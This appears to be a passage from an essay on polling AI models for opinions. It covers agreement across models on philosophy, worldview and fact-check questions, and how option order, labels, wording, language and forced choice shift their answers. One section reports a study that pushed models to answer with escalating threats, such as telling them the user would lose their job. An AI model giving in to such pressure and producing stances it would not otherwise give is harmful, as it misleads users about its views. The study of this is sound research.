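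Opper's labels aren't consistent either. Opper's *Should people avoid asking leading questions of LLMs* records a poll of six small or older models. The user's question ended with "or are you an idiot?", and the two options were "Avoid asking leading questions" and "I'm an idiot". The page labels the 5-to-1 vote a supermajority in one place and "No agreement" in another. The second label apparently requires unanimity. By that standard, 64% of all sessions on the site ended without agreement, even though 65% reached agreement by Opper's usual standard.

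Llama 3.1 8B, the one dissenter in that poll, voted for "I'm an idiot" but explained that leading questions can be a useful technique. Neither option matched that view, so the vote count misrepresents the only real disagreement in the session.

The 65% agreement rate also covers questions of every kind. Panels agreed less often on each of the ten subjects that users raised most, including space (59%), religion (48%), democracy (43%) and OpenAI (37%). About half is a better estimate for contested subjects, although a model assigned the topic labels and may have made some mistakes.

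AI was the most popular subject, with 1,831 sessions and agreement in 45% of them. Yet Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, found surprisingly similar preferences across models on many questions about AI strategy. The models were fairly comfortable with futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, and they generally rejected bargains with rogue AIs. They disagreed more sharply about human authority and about how to enforce a pause in AI development. Gundlach calls the work preliminary, and it cost less than $20 to run. But it suggests that models agree on some questions about AI and disagree on others. If so, an agreement rate for the whole subject depends on which questions people asked.

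### Questions that divide philosophers

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, asked professional philosophers for their positions on the main disputes in philosophy. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, later gave the same survey to a variety of AI models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that most of the models often agreed with each other even where philosophers tend to disagree. This was surprising because companies market some of the models, such as Claude and Grok, as ideologically different. The models also differed from philosophers on particular questions, for example by favouring vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat.

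*LLMs views on philosophy 2026* (2026) describes a similar exercise, with five runs per model at default temperature, and gives percentages for both groups. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from those percentages, show the chance that two answers picked at random would agree on whether to accept the position.

| Position | Models | Philosophers | Two model answers agree | Two philosophers agree |
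|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial categories should be revised | 83% | 32% | 72% | 56% |
| Deflationary realism about what exists | 83% | 28% | 72% | 60% |
| There is a hard problem of consciousness | 90% | 62% | 82% | 53% |

Deflationary realism holds, roughly, that questions about what exists have true answers but not deep ones. The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why brain processes come with any experience.

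On these three questions, the models' answers are more uniform than the philosophers', which fits Freeborn's finding. But each philosopher is counted once, while the model percentages combine repeated answers from each model. A figure of 83% could mean that five in six models always accept the position, or that every model accepts it five times in six. The figure could also change if the panel included more models from one company.

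All the models agreed on a few questions. In every run, every model accepted a priori knowledge, which is knowledge that doesn't depend on experience. No model would push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing several others. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible sum of money. A reliable predictor has put a larger sum in the box only if it foresaw that you would take the box alone. The strongest models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, took only the closed box every time.

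*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports the same unanimity on Newcomb's problem and on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability. Its author suggests that these answers may be more common in the training text, perhaps because of who writes about decision theory online. They may also be easier to reach by reasoning in words, since it is simpler to pick the option that pays most, or the people who rated replies during post-training may have preferred them. Each of these explanations would lead models to agree whether or not the answers were right. The author treats the exercise as exploratory, and the votes alone don't show which explanation is correct.

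Some of the agreement appears only under certain prompts. Freeborn noticed that the models' positions resemble those of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven models, some tested at several reasoning settings. When asked which jobs are morally best, the models typically hedged. When the prompt added that people disagree but the model should pick an answer, they gave advice typical of effective altruists. A survey using only the first prompt would have found that the models agree in being noncommittal, and would have missed their agreement on a contested moral outlook.

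*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* (January 2025) asked five models how they would answer the survey's questions "if you had opinions on them". This wording invites a model to imagine having opinions, so its reply may describe a plausible character rather than the position it would take if a user simply asked.

### Simulated philosophers

Asking a model to imitate a particular philosopher is a different task. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, researchers gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their demographics and specialisms, and had the models predict each person's survey answers. The predictions varied less than the real answers and were too strongly correlated across questions, which produced an artificial consensus. This was partly because the models predicted very similar views for specialists in the same field.

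That result is an error because the real philosophers' answers are on record and the models failed to reproduce their variety. Freeborn's result can't be an error of this kind, because each model was answering for itself and a group of models doesn't have to divide as philosophers do. How well a model imitates philosophers also doesn't show whether it has a stable position of its own. The two findings could share a cause, such as training that narrows the range of views a model tends to produce, but neither study establishes one.

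### Agreement without a list of options

Surveys such as PhilPapers offer only a few positions, so some agreement is likely by chance. But models can also agree when they are free to say anything. For *Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans* (2026), ModelCompare, a company that runs a model comparison site, asked 12 models from ten labs three times each for their most controversial opinion of humans. ModelCompare judged that 29 of the 35 answers expressed the same idea, that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth. Seven models expressed it every time.

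The count depends on how similar two answers must be to count as the same. ModelCompare's 29 matches include a remark by GPT-6 Astra about humanity's "talent for making convenience look like principle", which is about self-deception but doesn't mention belonging, so a stricter reader would count fewer. Even so, there are so many things to say about humans that independent respondents would be very unlikely to give such similar answers by chance. The request may explain some of the similarity, since few good answers sound controversial without insulting a particular group.

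### Eight models and 119 positions

Lopez-Sola and colleagues controlled their panel and questions more carefully. Their eight models came from six labs and ranged from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models answered each of the 42 forced-choice questions in the worldview survey separately, ten times, without a system prompt. The questions offered 119 positions in total, and the models agreed on about half of them.

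The researchers counted a position as agreed if all eight models chose it in all ten runs, or if none of them ever did. Counting positions that nobody chose makes agreement easier to reach. If a question has three options and the models split evenly between two of them, the third still counts as agreed. Requiring all 80 answers to match makes agreement harder. If each model had a 99% chance of choosing an option in each run, all 80 answers would match only 45% of the time. Agreement on half the positions therefore doesn't mean agreement on half the questions, and it can't be compared directly with AI Roundtable, where 36% of sessions were unanimous.

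Many of the shared answers were moderate or hard to object to. The models described human nature as shaped by both biology and environment, and as both rational and irrational. They also endorsed equality between people, harmony with nature and the view that life is worth living. Some shared answers were more distinctive, including the views that the social and political order is unjust and that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego.

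The models disagreed most about whether morality has a transcendent source, whether tradition is a source of knowledge and whether the group comes before the individual. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, endorsed collectivism. The models' answers were reasonably stable across runs, so this looks like a difference between models rather than random variation, but two models are too few to show that it comes from where their developers are based.

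This survey has no human results for comparison. People might agree on just as many of the positions, especially the moderate ones, so the study can't show that models are unusually uniform in their worldviews. The study's other survey, 18 items on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, does allow a comparison, because 5,171 adults had answered it earlier. The models' scores were closer together than the adults' and lower on average on all four scales. The adults were mostly American volunteers, so other populations might score differently.

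The study has no survey data for Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined to complete either questionnaire. Agreement among the models that answer a survey may be higher or lower than it would be if every model answered.

### Where the agreement comes from

Lopez-Sola and colleagues take the agreement between different labs' models as a sign that the models' worldviews depend more on how developers build models in general than on any one model. They tested part of this explanation by comparing Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. Post-training lowered the model's scores for good, safe and alive from within the human range to below it, near the scores of the eight-model panel. The score for enticing, which was already just below the human range, didn't change significantly.

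This supports the idea that post-training makes models' outlook bleaker. The researchers suggest this may happen because a model trained to anticipate harm in users' requests comes to represent the world as more dangerous. They also cite experiments on smaller Llama and Gemma models, in which removing the internal activity associated with refusals moved the models' answers on belief surveys closer to people's. These experiments are stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of two finished models, because the experimenters changed one thing and observed the result.

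The Llama comparison explains much less about why models agree with each other. The researchers gave the two versions only the 18-item survey, while the agreement on half of all positions came from the other survey. More basically, a single pair can show that scores shifted, but not that the differences between models shrank. Testing that would require base models from several companies. If those already agreed with each other, their shared training text would explain the agreement better than post-training. On the evidence so far, both could contribute.

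### The World Values Survey and the language of the question

*The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 models, about three times as many as the Oxford study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues covered. Researchers have also given this survey to people in many countries, so readers can compare a model's answers with those of national populations. But 25 related models may provide no more information than a few independent ones, and adding models doesn't reduce the effect of the language in which the questions are asked.

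The language of a question can have a large effect on a model's answer. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 items from one questionnaire to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. A reader who saw only the English results might conclude that GPT and DeepSeek have similar values, when much of the resemblance came from the English wording.

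An agreement rate pooled across languages can hide differences between them. Users of AI Roundtable have asked 15,935 questions in English and 13,824 in Japanese, and the site's agreement rate averages over both sets of sessions. The two sets may differ in their topics and panels, and the language itself may also affect how often models agree.

### Factual claims and the middle of the scale

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models with web search on 1,000 recent claims from users of the fact-checking platform Lenz. These claims are closer to having settled answers than many contested questions are. Each model rated every claim as True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False, with no option to abstain. All five models returned a usable verdict on 997 claims. They were unanimous on 37% of these, and no verdict had a majority on 11%.

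Most of the disagreements were small. On 40% of all claims, the verdicts differed by one step, such as True against Mostly True. On 23% they differed by at least two steps, and on 3% one model answered True while another answered False. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.77. By the usual convention, that is high enough for tentative conclusions but too low to treat the models as interchangeable.

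The five models disagreed more often about verdicts in the middle of the scale than about those at the ends. When at least three models chose True, all five did so 54% of the time. The figure was 51% for False, but 5% for Mostly True, 7% for Mixed and 11% for Mostly False. *Beyond Benchmarks* suggests this may be because well-established claims are easier to judge, or because the models draw the lines between verdicts in different places.

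The verdict totals for each model support the second explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the three middle verdicts for about 16% of claims, and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research used them for about 56%. So on at least 40% of claims, Sonar must have chosen a middle verdict where Gemini chose True or False. The two models disagreed on 51% of claims, so most of their disagreements were of this kind. They might have read the evidence similarly but disagreed about whether a small inaccuracy turns True into Mostly True.

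However, a difference in habits can't explain every dispute, and the models' stated confidence gives some indication of which claims were hard. Their verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of the claims where all five rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, but on 54% of the claims where at least one gave a rating of 6 or lower.

The pattern is almost the reverse of the one in the worldview survey, where several of the shared answers were compromises such as "both rational and irrational". The response formats may explain the difference. A question about human nature that offers "both" has one obvious compromise answer, while a partly true claim could reasonably fit any of three neighbouring verdicts on Lenz's scale. A pollster who sees models agree on a compromise should therefore check how many other compromises were available.

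*Beyond Benchmarks* also argues that the disagreement sets a minimum for the models' error rate. If exactly one verdict is the most nearly correct for each claim, then at least one model must be wrong whenever they aren't unanimous, which was the case for 63% of claims. The reasoning is valid, but the assumption is doubtful for claims on the border between two verdicts, as the study acknowledges. The assumption is false for many unsettled questions. For example, if two models disagree about whether tradition is a source of knowledge, it doesn't follow that one of them made a mistake.

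Claude Fable 5, one of the five models the study names, gave no valid verdict on 145 claims. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 for those claims and got valid verdicts on 142, so about one in seven of the verdicts under Fable 5's name came from Opus 4.8. Replacing the missing answers kept the panel at five, but it hid how often Fable 5 didn't answer.

### What a survey in one format can establish

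A survey with a single response format can show how the named models answer under the conditions tested, which is useful when those conditions resemble the way people use the models. For example, Gemini and Sonar gave the same verdict on only 49% of Lenz's claims, which is relevant to someone choosing between them as a fact-checker. Repeating a survey with the same questions and settings can also show how a new version of a model differs from the last one, if the model answers consistently enough for the change to be detectable.

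The margins of error in such surveys are easy to misread. Lenz reports a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 66% for the share of claims without unanimity. That interval reflects only random variation in which claims people submitted, and Lenz warns that it is probably too narrow even for that, because users often submit related claims together. It does not account for how the result might change with a different scale, prompt or set of models.

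Repeating the questions has the same limitation. Ten runs of the worldview survey, or five of the PhilPapers questions, show only how consistently a model answers the questions as worded. AI Roundtable doesn't repeat questions within a session, so a 3–3 split there could come from six models with no stable answer.

An earlier version of Lenz's survey used a different set of models and four verdicts, with "Misleading" in place of "Mixed" and "Mostly False". Lenz tells readers not to compare the numbers from the two versions. To find out how much of the difference in results came from the scale, Lenz would have had to give the same models the same claims in both formats.

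## Experiments on the order, labels and wording of questions

Researchers test how much a question's presentation affects a model's answer by changing one feature of the prompt and keeping the model, the meaning and the set of options the same. The simplest change is to reverse the order of the options.

### A model that always picks option A

Suppose a pollster asks whether surrogate mothers should have the right to change their minds and keep the child, with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No". A model that always picks A will answer "yes". If the pollster reverses the options, to "A. No" and "B. Yes", the same model will answer "no", which would look like a change of opinion even though the model still picks A.

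Asking in both orders exposes the problem, as these three invented models show:

| Model | "Yes" when it is option A | "Yes" when it is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks "yes" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Averaging the answers from the two orders removes the false change of opinion, but it also makes the first model look the same as the coin-flipper. We can distinguish them only by how much each model's answers differ between the two orders.

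Real models usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose a model picks A out of habit with probability b, and otherwise picks "yes" with probability q. Then

P("yes" when it is option A) = b + (1 − b)q

P("yes" when it is option B) = (1 − b)q.

The gap between the two results is b, and their average is b/2 + (1 − b)q. If b is 0.4 and the model always says "yes" when it isn't answering from habit, the two results are 100% and 60%, and the average is 80%. So averaging over orders gives neither option an advantage, but it moves the result closer to an even split and can make a firm leaning look weaker than it is.

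### The American Community Survey experiment

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied this method to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly demographic survey, and compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people. The questions are about facts of one person's life, such as sex, health insurance and whether the person has given birth in the past year. A model has no such facts to report, so the experiment tested whether its probabilities vary with a question's content as a population's answers do.

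In the researchers' illustration, a model gives a probability of 0.82 to "A. Yes" and 0.11 to "B. No" on the question about giving birth, or 88% "yes" after rescaling. With the options reversed, it gives 0.80 to "A. No" and 0.15 to "B. Yes", or 16% "yes". The two results average 52%, and the 72-point gap between them is b in the formula above, so habit accounts for most of this model's answers.

For questions with more options, the researchers kept the letters in alphabetical order and put the answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many. They defined a model's A-bias as the average probability of A minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. In the illustration, the average probability of A is 0.86, so the A-bias is 0.36. All the models had substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Models with post-training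 had about as much A-bias as base models.

In an ordinary list, A is also the first option, so a preference for A could be a preference for the first position. To check, the researchers moved the letter A to random positions. The models still favoured it, so at least part of the bias comes from the label.

After averaging over orders, the base models gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question. The differences between small and large models seen in the original order disappeared. The answers of models with post-training varied more from question to question, but mostly came no closer to those of the American population. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

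A model that chooses every answer equally often can appear to share the opinions of a particular group of people. Suppose one group splits 50–50 on a yes/no question and another splits 90–10. On the OpinionQA measure, a model that answers 50–50 gets a perfect alignment of 1 with the first group and 0.6 with the second. This difference isn't evidence that the first group wrote more of the training text, because answering at random would produce the same scores.

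Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in OpinionQA too. Base models best matched lower-income and politically moderate people, but these are also the income and political groups whose answers are closest to uniform, so the match is weak evidence of whose views the models learned. The evidence that human raters shifted models towards liberal and educated people also looks weaker. Three later chat models showed a different pattern of alignment from other models in the original order, but after the correction their pattern closely matched that of their base models.

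### First option or last

Other experiments have found a preference for the last option. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models, most of them from 2024, on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, repeating every version 25 times. Reversing the scale made the option that moved from first place to last more popular in all nine models. Llama 3.1 8B chose that option more than 20 times as often when it came last.

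This doesn't necessarily contradict the A-bias result, because Rupprecht and colleagues used numbered options and collected written answers, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used letters and token probabilities. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the direction of the bias as disputed and its size as well established. For models that return only text, it recommends asking questions with the options in different orders, because telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias.

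These models are now old, and newer tests generally find less bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found less bias in larger models, and adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced it in almost all of them. But this test used questions with correct answers. Working out the correct answer can lead a model to choose it wherever it appears, while reasoning about an unsettled question may not favor one option in the same way.

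*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small effects of order and labels across six models. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which shifted by up to 23 percentage points towards the last-listed option in a yes/no format. In an open format, the largest effect was 16 points towards the first-listed option. A correction that assumes a fixed preference for the first or last option could therefore make some results worse.

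Small average effects can also hide changes on individual questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social bias that included an "unknown" option, and rotated the options through all three positions. A single fixed order would have misstated the overall share of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer depending on the order. Someone polling a model on only one question can't assume that such changes will cancel out.

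The largest recent effect comes from Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*. They gave models from four open families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) three factual tests and three questionnaires about politics and values. For each question, they measured the share of prompt variants on which the model gave its most common answer:

| Change | Factual tests | Questionnaires |
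|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Different labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Different layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Different option order | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The scores for option order may reflect how the researchers counted answers. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched new labels to the original options, but not whether they did the same after reordering. If they compared letters, a model that chose the same answer in all four positions would give four different letters and score only 0.25, while a model that always picked A would score 1. The low score on the factual tests fits this explanation, because a model that can answer a question correctly should choose the same answer in any position. The synonym and paraphrase scores don't have this problem, and they suggest that rewording a question affects answers only slightly more for opinions than for facts.

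### Whether models have human response biases

People's survey answers also shift with order and wording, and models might have learned the same habits from human text. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* tested this on nine models with 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in a way known to shift people's answers, such as a reversed list of options or a wording that invites agreement. Others differed in ways people normally ignore, such as typing errors. A model that responded like a person would shift in the same direction as people's answers on the first set of pairs and barely change on the second.

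The models generally failed this test, especially those trained on human feedback. Even when a model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, they also shifted in response to changes that don't affect people. The typing errors are an important control because, if a misspelt word has a similar effect, a shift in the same direction as people's is weak evidence that it has the same cause.

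Rupprecht and colleagues call their models' preference for the last option human-like, since people often favour the last option when an interviewer reads a list aloud. A common explanation is that listeners remember the end of the list best, but this doesn't easily apply to a model, whose prompt contains the whole list. Typing errors also changed these models' answers.

People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models, including reasoning models, can also have a strong bias, towards "yes" in some models and towards "no" in others. This can create a false majority in a panel of models. If four of six models lean towards "yes", the panel could vote 4–2 for a proposal and then 4–2 for its opposite.

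### Cultural values in different formats

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, studied what such shifts mean for claims about models' cultural values. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four-point scales. One version of the scale ran from 1 for "Very important" to 4 for "Not at all important", and another reversed the order. They also varied whether the model had to reply with the option's number or its text.

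On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift in a model's answers often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries whose people had answered the same questions. A model would shift by about that much if it moved one step in the same direction on a third of the questions, since one step on a four-point scale is a third of the range. Small models can shift further. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) flipped the scale for a small Phi-3 model playing human personas, and its average answers moved by about 0.20.

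The comparison with countries shows that a model could appear closer to Japan than to Brazil because of how a researcher numbered the options. It doesn't show that models are less stable than people, because a country's score averages over many people, which brings countries closer together, and nobody gave the human respondents both versions.

Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural values in hiring decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and then asked the five models to rate the letters. The effect of the format depended on the value. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the average by 0.77 for letters that contrasted long-term and short-term outlooks, but by only 0.015 for letters that differed in their acceptance of hierarchy. The effect of rating two letters against each other instead of separately varied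 less, from 0.025 to 0.168. Each change had a statistically significant effect for three of the six values. A single error margin for format would therefore not fit all the questions in a survey.

### The language of the question

Translating a question changes every word but should keep the meaning. Han and Liu used the official English and Chinese wordings of the World Values Survey and asked each question 300 times per model and language, enough to compare the distributions of answers. The distributions barely differed between languages on most questions, but differed greatly on a minority. Answers in simplified and traditional Chinese resembled each other much more than either resembled the English answers.

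The finding that answers cluster by language more than by model is compatible with most individual answers staying the same when the question is translated. In a poll on one question, the answer could change or stay the same, and only asking in both languages would show which.

Language also changed how models responded to persuasion. Han and Liu added short passages with facts and arguments from a conservative or liberal point of view. The conservative passages had their largest effect in English and the liberal ones in simplified Chinese. A researcher who tested only one language could conclude that models are easier to push in one political direction, even though the opposite holds in the other language.

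### Loaded terms and premises

People on opposite sides of a dispute often use different words for the same thing. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such words on ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, with questions on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one pair, one question was whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other was whether it should give military assistance to "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation".

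Across all ten models, using terms associated with one side moved answers towards that side by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The effect was largest for the war in Gaza (1.10) and smallest for immigration (0.28). Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% of pairs for the three closed models.

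The closed models' average combines very different results. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%. Some current closed models are therefore sensitive to loaded terms, but not all are. All three models answered with reasoning turned off, so the results may differ when they reason first.

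Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms aren't strictly equivalent. "Unprovoked", for example, adds a claim about how the war began. A model that supports aid more strongly after reading that word may be accepting a premise in the question, as a person might. It may also be adapting to the political views that the wording suggests the user holds. In a separate test, the researchers put a short biography of the user before an otherwise unchanged question. The average gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Adaptation to the user is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for the effect of loaded terms too.

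The researchers found a larger average effect, 1.14 points, when they changed a question's premises. The multiple-choice part of this result is harder to interpret. One statement about immigration was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and the opposing one was that immigration lowers wages, but both could be true. A model that agrees with both appears to change sides, because the scoring counts agreement with the second statement as opposition to immigration. A model that tends to say "yes" to any statement would get the same result. The paired terms avoid this problem because both versions propose the same policy.

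### Evidence that models are consistent

In 2024, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* found models to be more consistent than earlier work with the Political Compass Test had suggested. It used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, and measured how much answers changed across paraphrases, translations and related questions on a topic, and between multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the human participants, or more so.

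The measure of inconsistency is 0 if a model gives the same probabilities every time. With two options, its maximum is about 0.46, when a model switches completely between them. Across related questions on a topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and the human participants averaged 0.29. But Llama 3's scores ranged from 0 on women's rights to about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum.

The conflict with the other experiments comes partly from the choice of models. The larger models in this study showed no order bias, while smaller ones such as Llama 2 7B did. Rupprecht and colleagues also found that larger models were steadier, and seven of the nine models they tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

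Some of the difference between studies also comes from their topics. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, so a study that includes questions about both Thanksgiving and euthanasia will find more consistency than one about euthanasia alone. For GPT-4o, the difference was only about 17%. Some of the variation on euthanasia may be reasonable, because the questions ask both whether it is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal, and someone can consistently answer "no" to one and "yes" to the other.

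The studies also measured robustness differently. Rupprecht and colleagues counted a model as fully robust on a question only if 25 repeats of the changed version produced exactly the same distribution of answers as 25 repeats of the original. A model can fail this test through random variation alone. If it chooses one of two options 80% of the time, two sets of 25 repeats of the same question would produce identical counts only about 14% of the time. The more favourable study compared token probabilities, which avoids this noise.

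However, the study's comparison with people favors models, because it recorded each person's answer as 100% or 0%. Someone who was nearly undecided and changed from "yes" to "no" therefore showed the maximum inconsistency of 0.46. A model whose probability of "yes" fell from 60% to 40% would score only about 0.07, although its most likely answer also changed. The study is therefore good evidence that large models' answers often stay the same when questions are reworded, but weaker evidence that they are steadier than people's.

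The same measure may explain why base models seemed more consistent than models with post-training. A base model that gives every option an equal probability on every question would get a perfect score. After correcting for order, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

### Choosing a presentation

These experiments show how much an answer depends on the question's presentation, but they don't identify the right presentation. When nothing favours one order of options, as with yes/no questions, it is reasonable to put each option in every position equally often. Rating scales are less clear-cut because they have a customary order. *Stance Drift* (2026) kept the usual order from agreement to disagreement in its main analysis because it reflects real questionnaires, and found that reversing it hardly changed the main result.

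Averaging cannot remove the effect of wording in the same way, because there is no complete list of wordings to average over. Suppose a model supports military aid to Ukraine when the question mentions "Russia's unprovoked invasion" and opposes it when the question mentions a "special military operation". Averaging the two gives 50% support. If the pollster adds a third version that says "the war in Ukraine", and the model supports aid there too, the average rises to 67%. The result depends on which wordings the pollster thought of.

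Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used questions from national election surveys as a baseline, because these were the closest available approximation to neutral wording. On average across loaded terms and premises, versions that favoured one side moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, and those that favoured the other moved them 0.23 points in the opposite direction. The models may have responded more readily to one political side, or the baseline may have been closer to the other side's wording. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because that would require knowing which wording is neutral.

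## Experiments on forcing a choice

Some experiments change which answers a model can give, rather than just reordering the options or rewording the question. They make the model pick a side and compare that choice with its replies when it can answer neutrally or write freely.

### The Political Compass Test

Much of the criticism of forced choice goes back to work with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

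*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier papers in which language models took the Political Compass Test. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four options. One paper described this as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases".

To see what models do without such pressure, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and the four options but didn't tell them to choose. They counted an answer as valid if it picked exactly one option. Four models, including both versions of GPT-4, gave no valid answers. Llama 2 13B gave a valid answer 45% of the time, and the most compliant model, from Mistral, did so 76% of the time.

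The researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. But 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 refused to answer. Another 22 argued for one side, a lean that the scoring didn't count.

Next, the researchers added instructions of increasing force. They started with "Only answer with the label", then told the model that it had to pick an option, then that the user would otherwise lose their job, and finally that the user's grandmother would die as well. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 81% of the time, and one Mistral model complied every time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned a lost job. A survey that used that threat would therefore have collected answers mostly from GPT-3.5 and the Mistral models. Because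 these figures measure only compliance, they don't show whether a model picks a different side when the instruction changes.

Two of the models that complied most with the format still changed their answers when the opening question was reworded, for example to ask for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 propositions under some wordings and disagreed with them under others, and a Mistral model did the same with 14. Each model's two most distant results on the compass were further apart than the positions the test's website gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

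Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model doesn't take sides by default, the side it picks when forced to choose is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. This is a good objection to using forced answers to describe how a model normally replies, but a weaker one when the aim is to find out whether a model that replies neutrally still leans to one side.

### Answers in free text

The same study also removed the four options and asked GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model to write about each proposition, for instance in a blog post or an opinion piece. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched human labels at least 99% of the time. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when it had options but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote about them. Mistral did the same on 23 propositions. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any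 proposition.

This one-way pattern suggests a difference in response style, such as a habit of agreeing with propositions in a questionnaire or of arguing against them in essays. Humans checked 200 of the texts and classified 79% as disagreeing with the proposition. Röttger and colleagues report that both models gave more right-wing and libertarian answers in free text, but a habit of disagreeing could also produce this result. Switching from "agree" to "disagree" moves a model to the right whenever agreeing is the left-wing answer, so the direction of the shift depends on how the questionnaire phrases its propositions.

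The writing prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so this experiment compared two kinds of forced choice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran a small test without that demand, using questions from their benchmark *CDEval*. The benchmark's questions are about cultural values, and each has two options, one for each side of a value. They gave GPT-4 about 60 of these questions without the options and read the replies. Five sixths presented both sides without preferring either.

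GPT-4 looked much more decided when it was given answer options. On a scale where 0.5 means no lean, it scored 0.77 for long-term over short-term thinking and 0.24 for accepting hierarchy. Readers could not tell from these scores alone that the model usually stayed balanced when it could write freely.

Studies disagree on whether free text gives more consistent answers than multiple choice. Röttger and colleagues found it slightly more consistent, though GPT-3.5 still gave contradictory answers across prompts on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* compared answers to related questions on the same topic and generally found free text somewhat less consistent. A Stability AI model was 57% more consistent with multiple choice, but Llama 2 was 20% less consistent. Some of this variation may come from how the free text was classified.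 Llama 3 was used to label which side each text took, and its agreement with two other models was good but not perfect, with a median kappa of 0.7.

### The World Values Survey without options

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, compared formats on ten questions from the World Values Survey. They told five models to answer as a married, well-educated man of 52 from Berlin, Dhaka or New York, and compared the answers with those of people in Germany, Bangladesh and the United States. The experiment therefore measured how well models imitate people from a country, not how they answer without a persona. It still shows whether changing the format can alter how closely a model's answers match people's.

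The table shows the average match across the five models when the researchers asked in English. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and answers that are close get partial credit.

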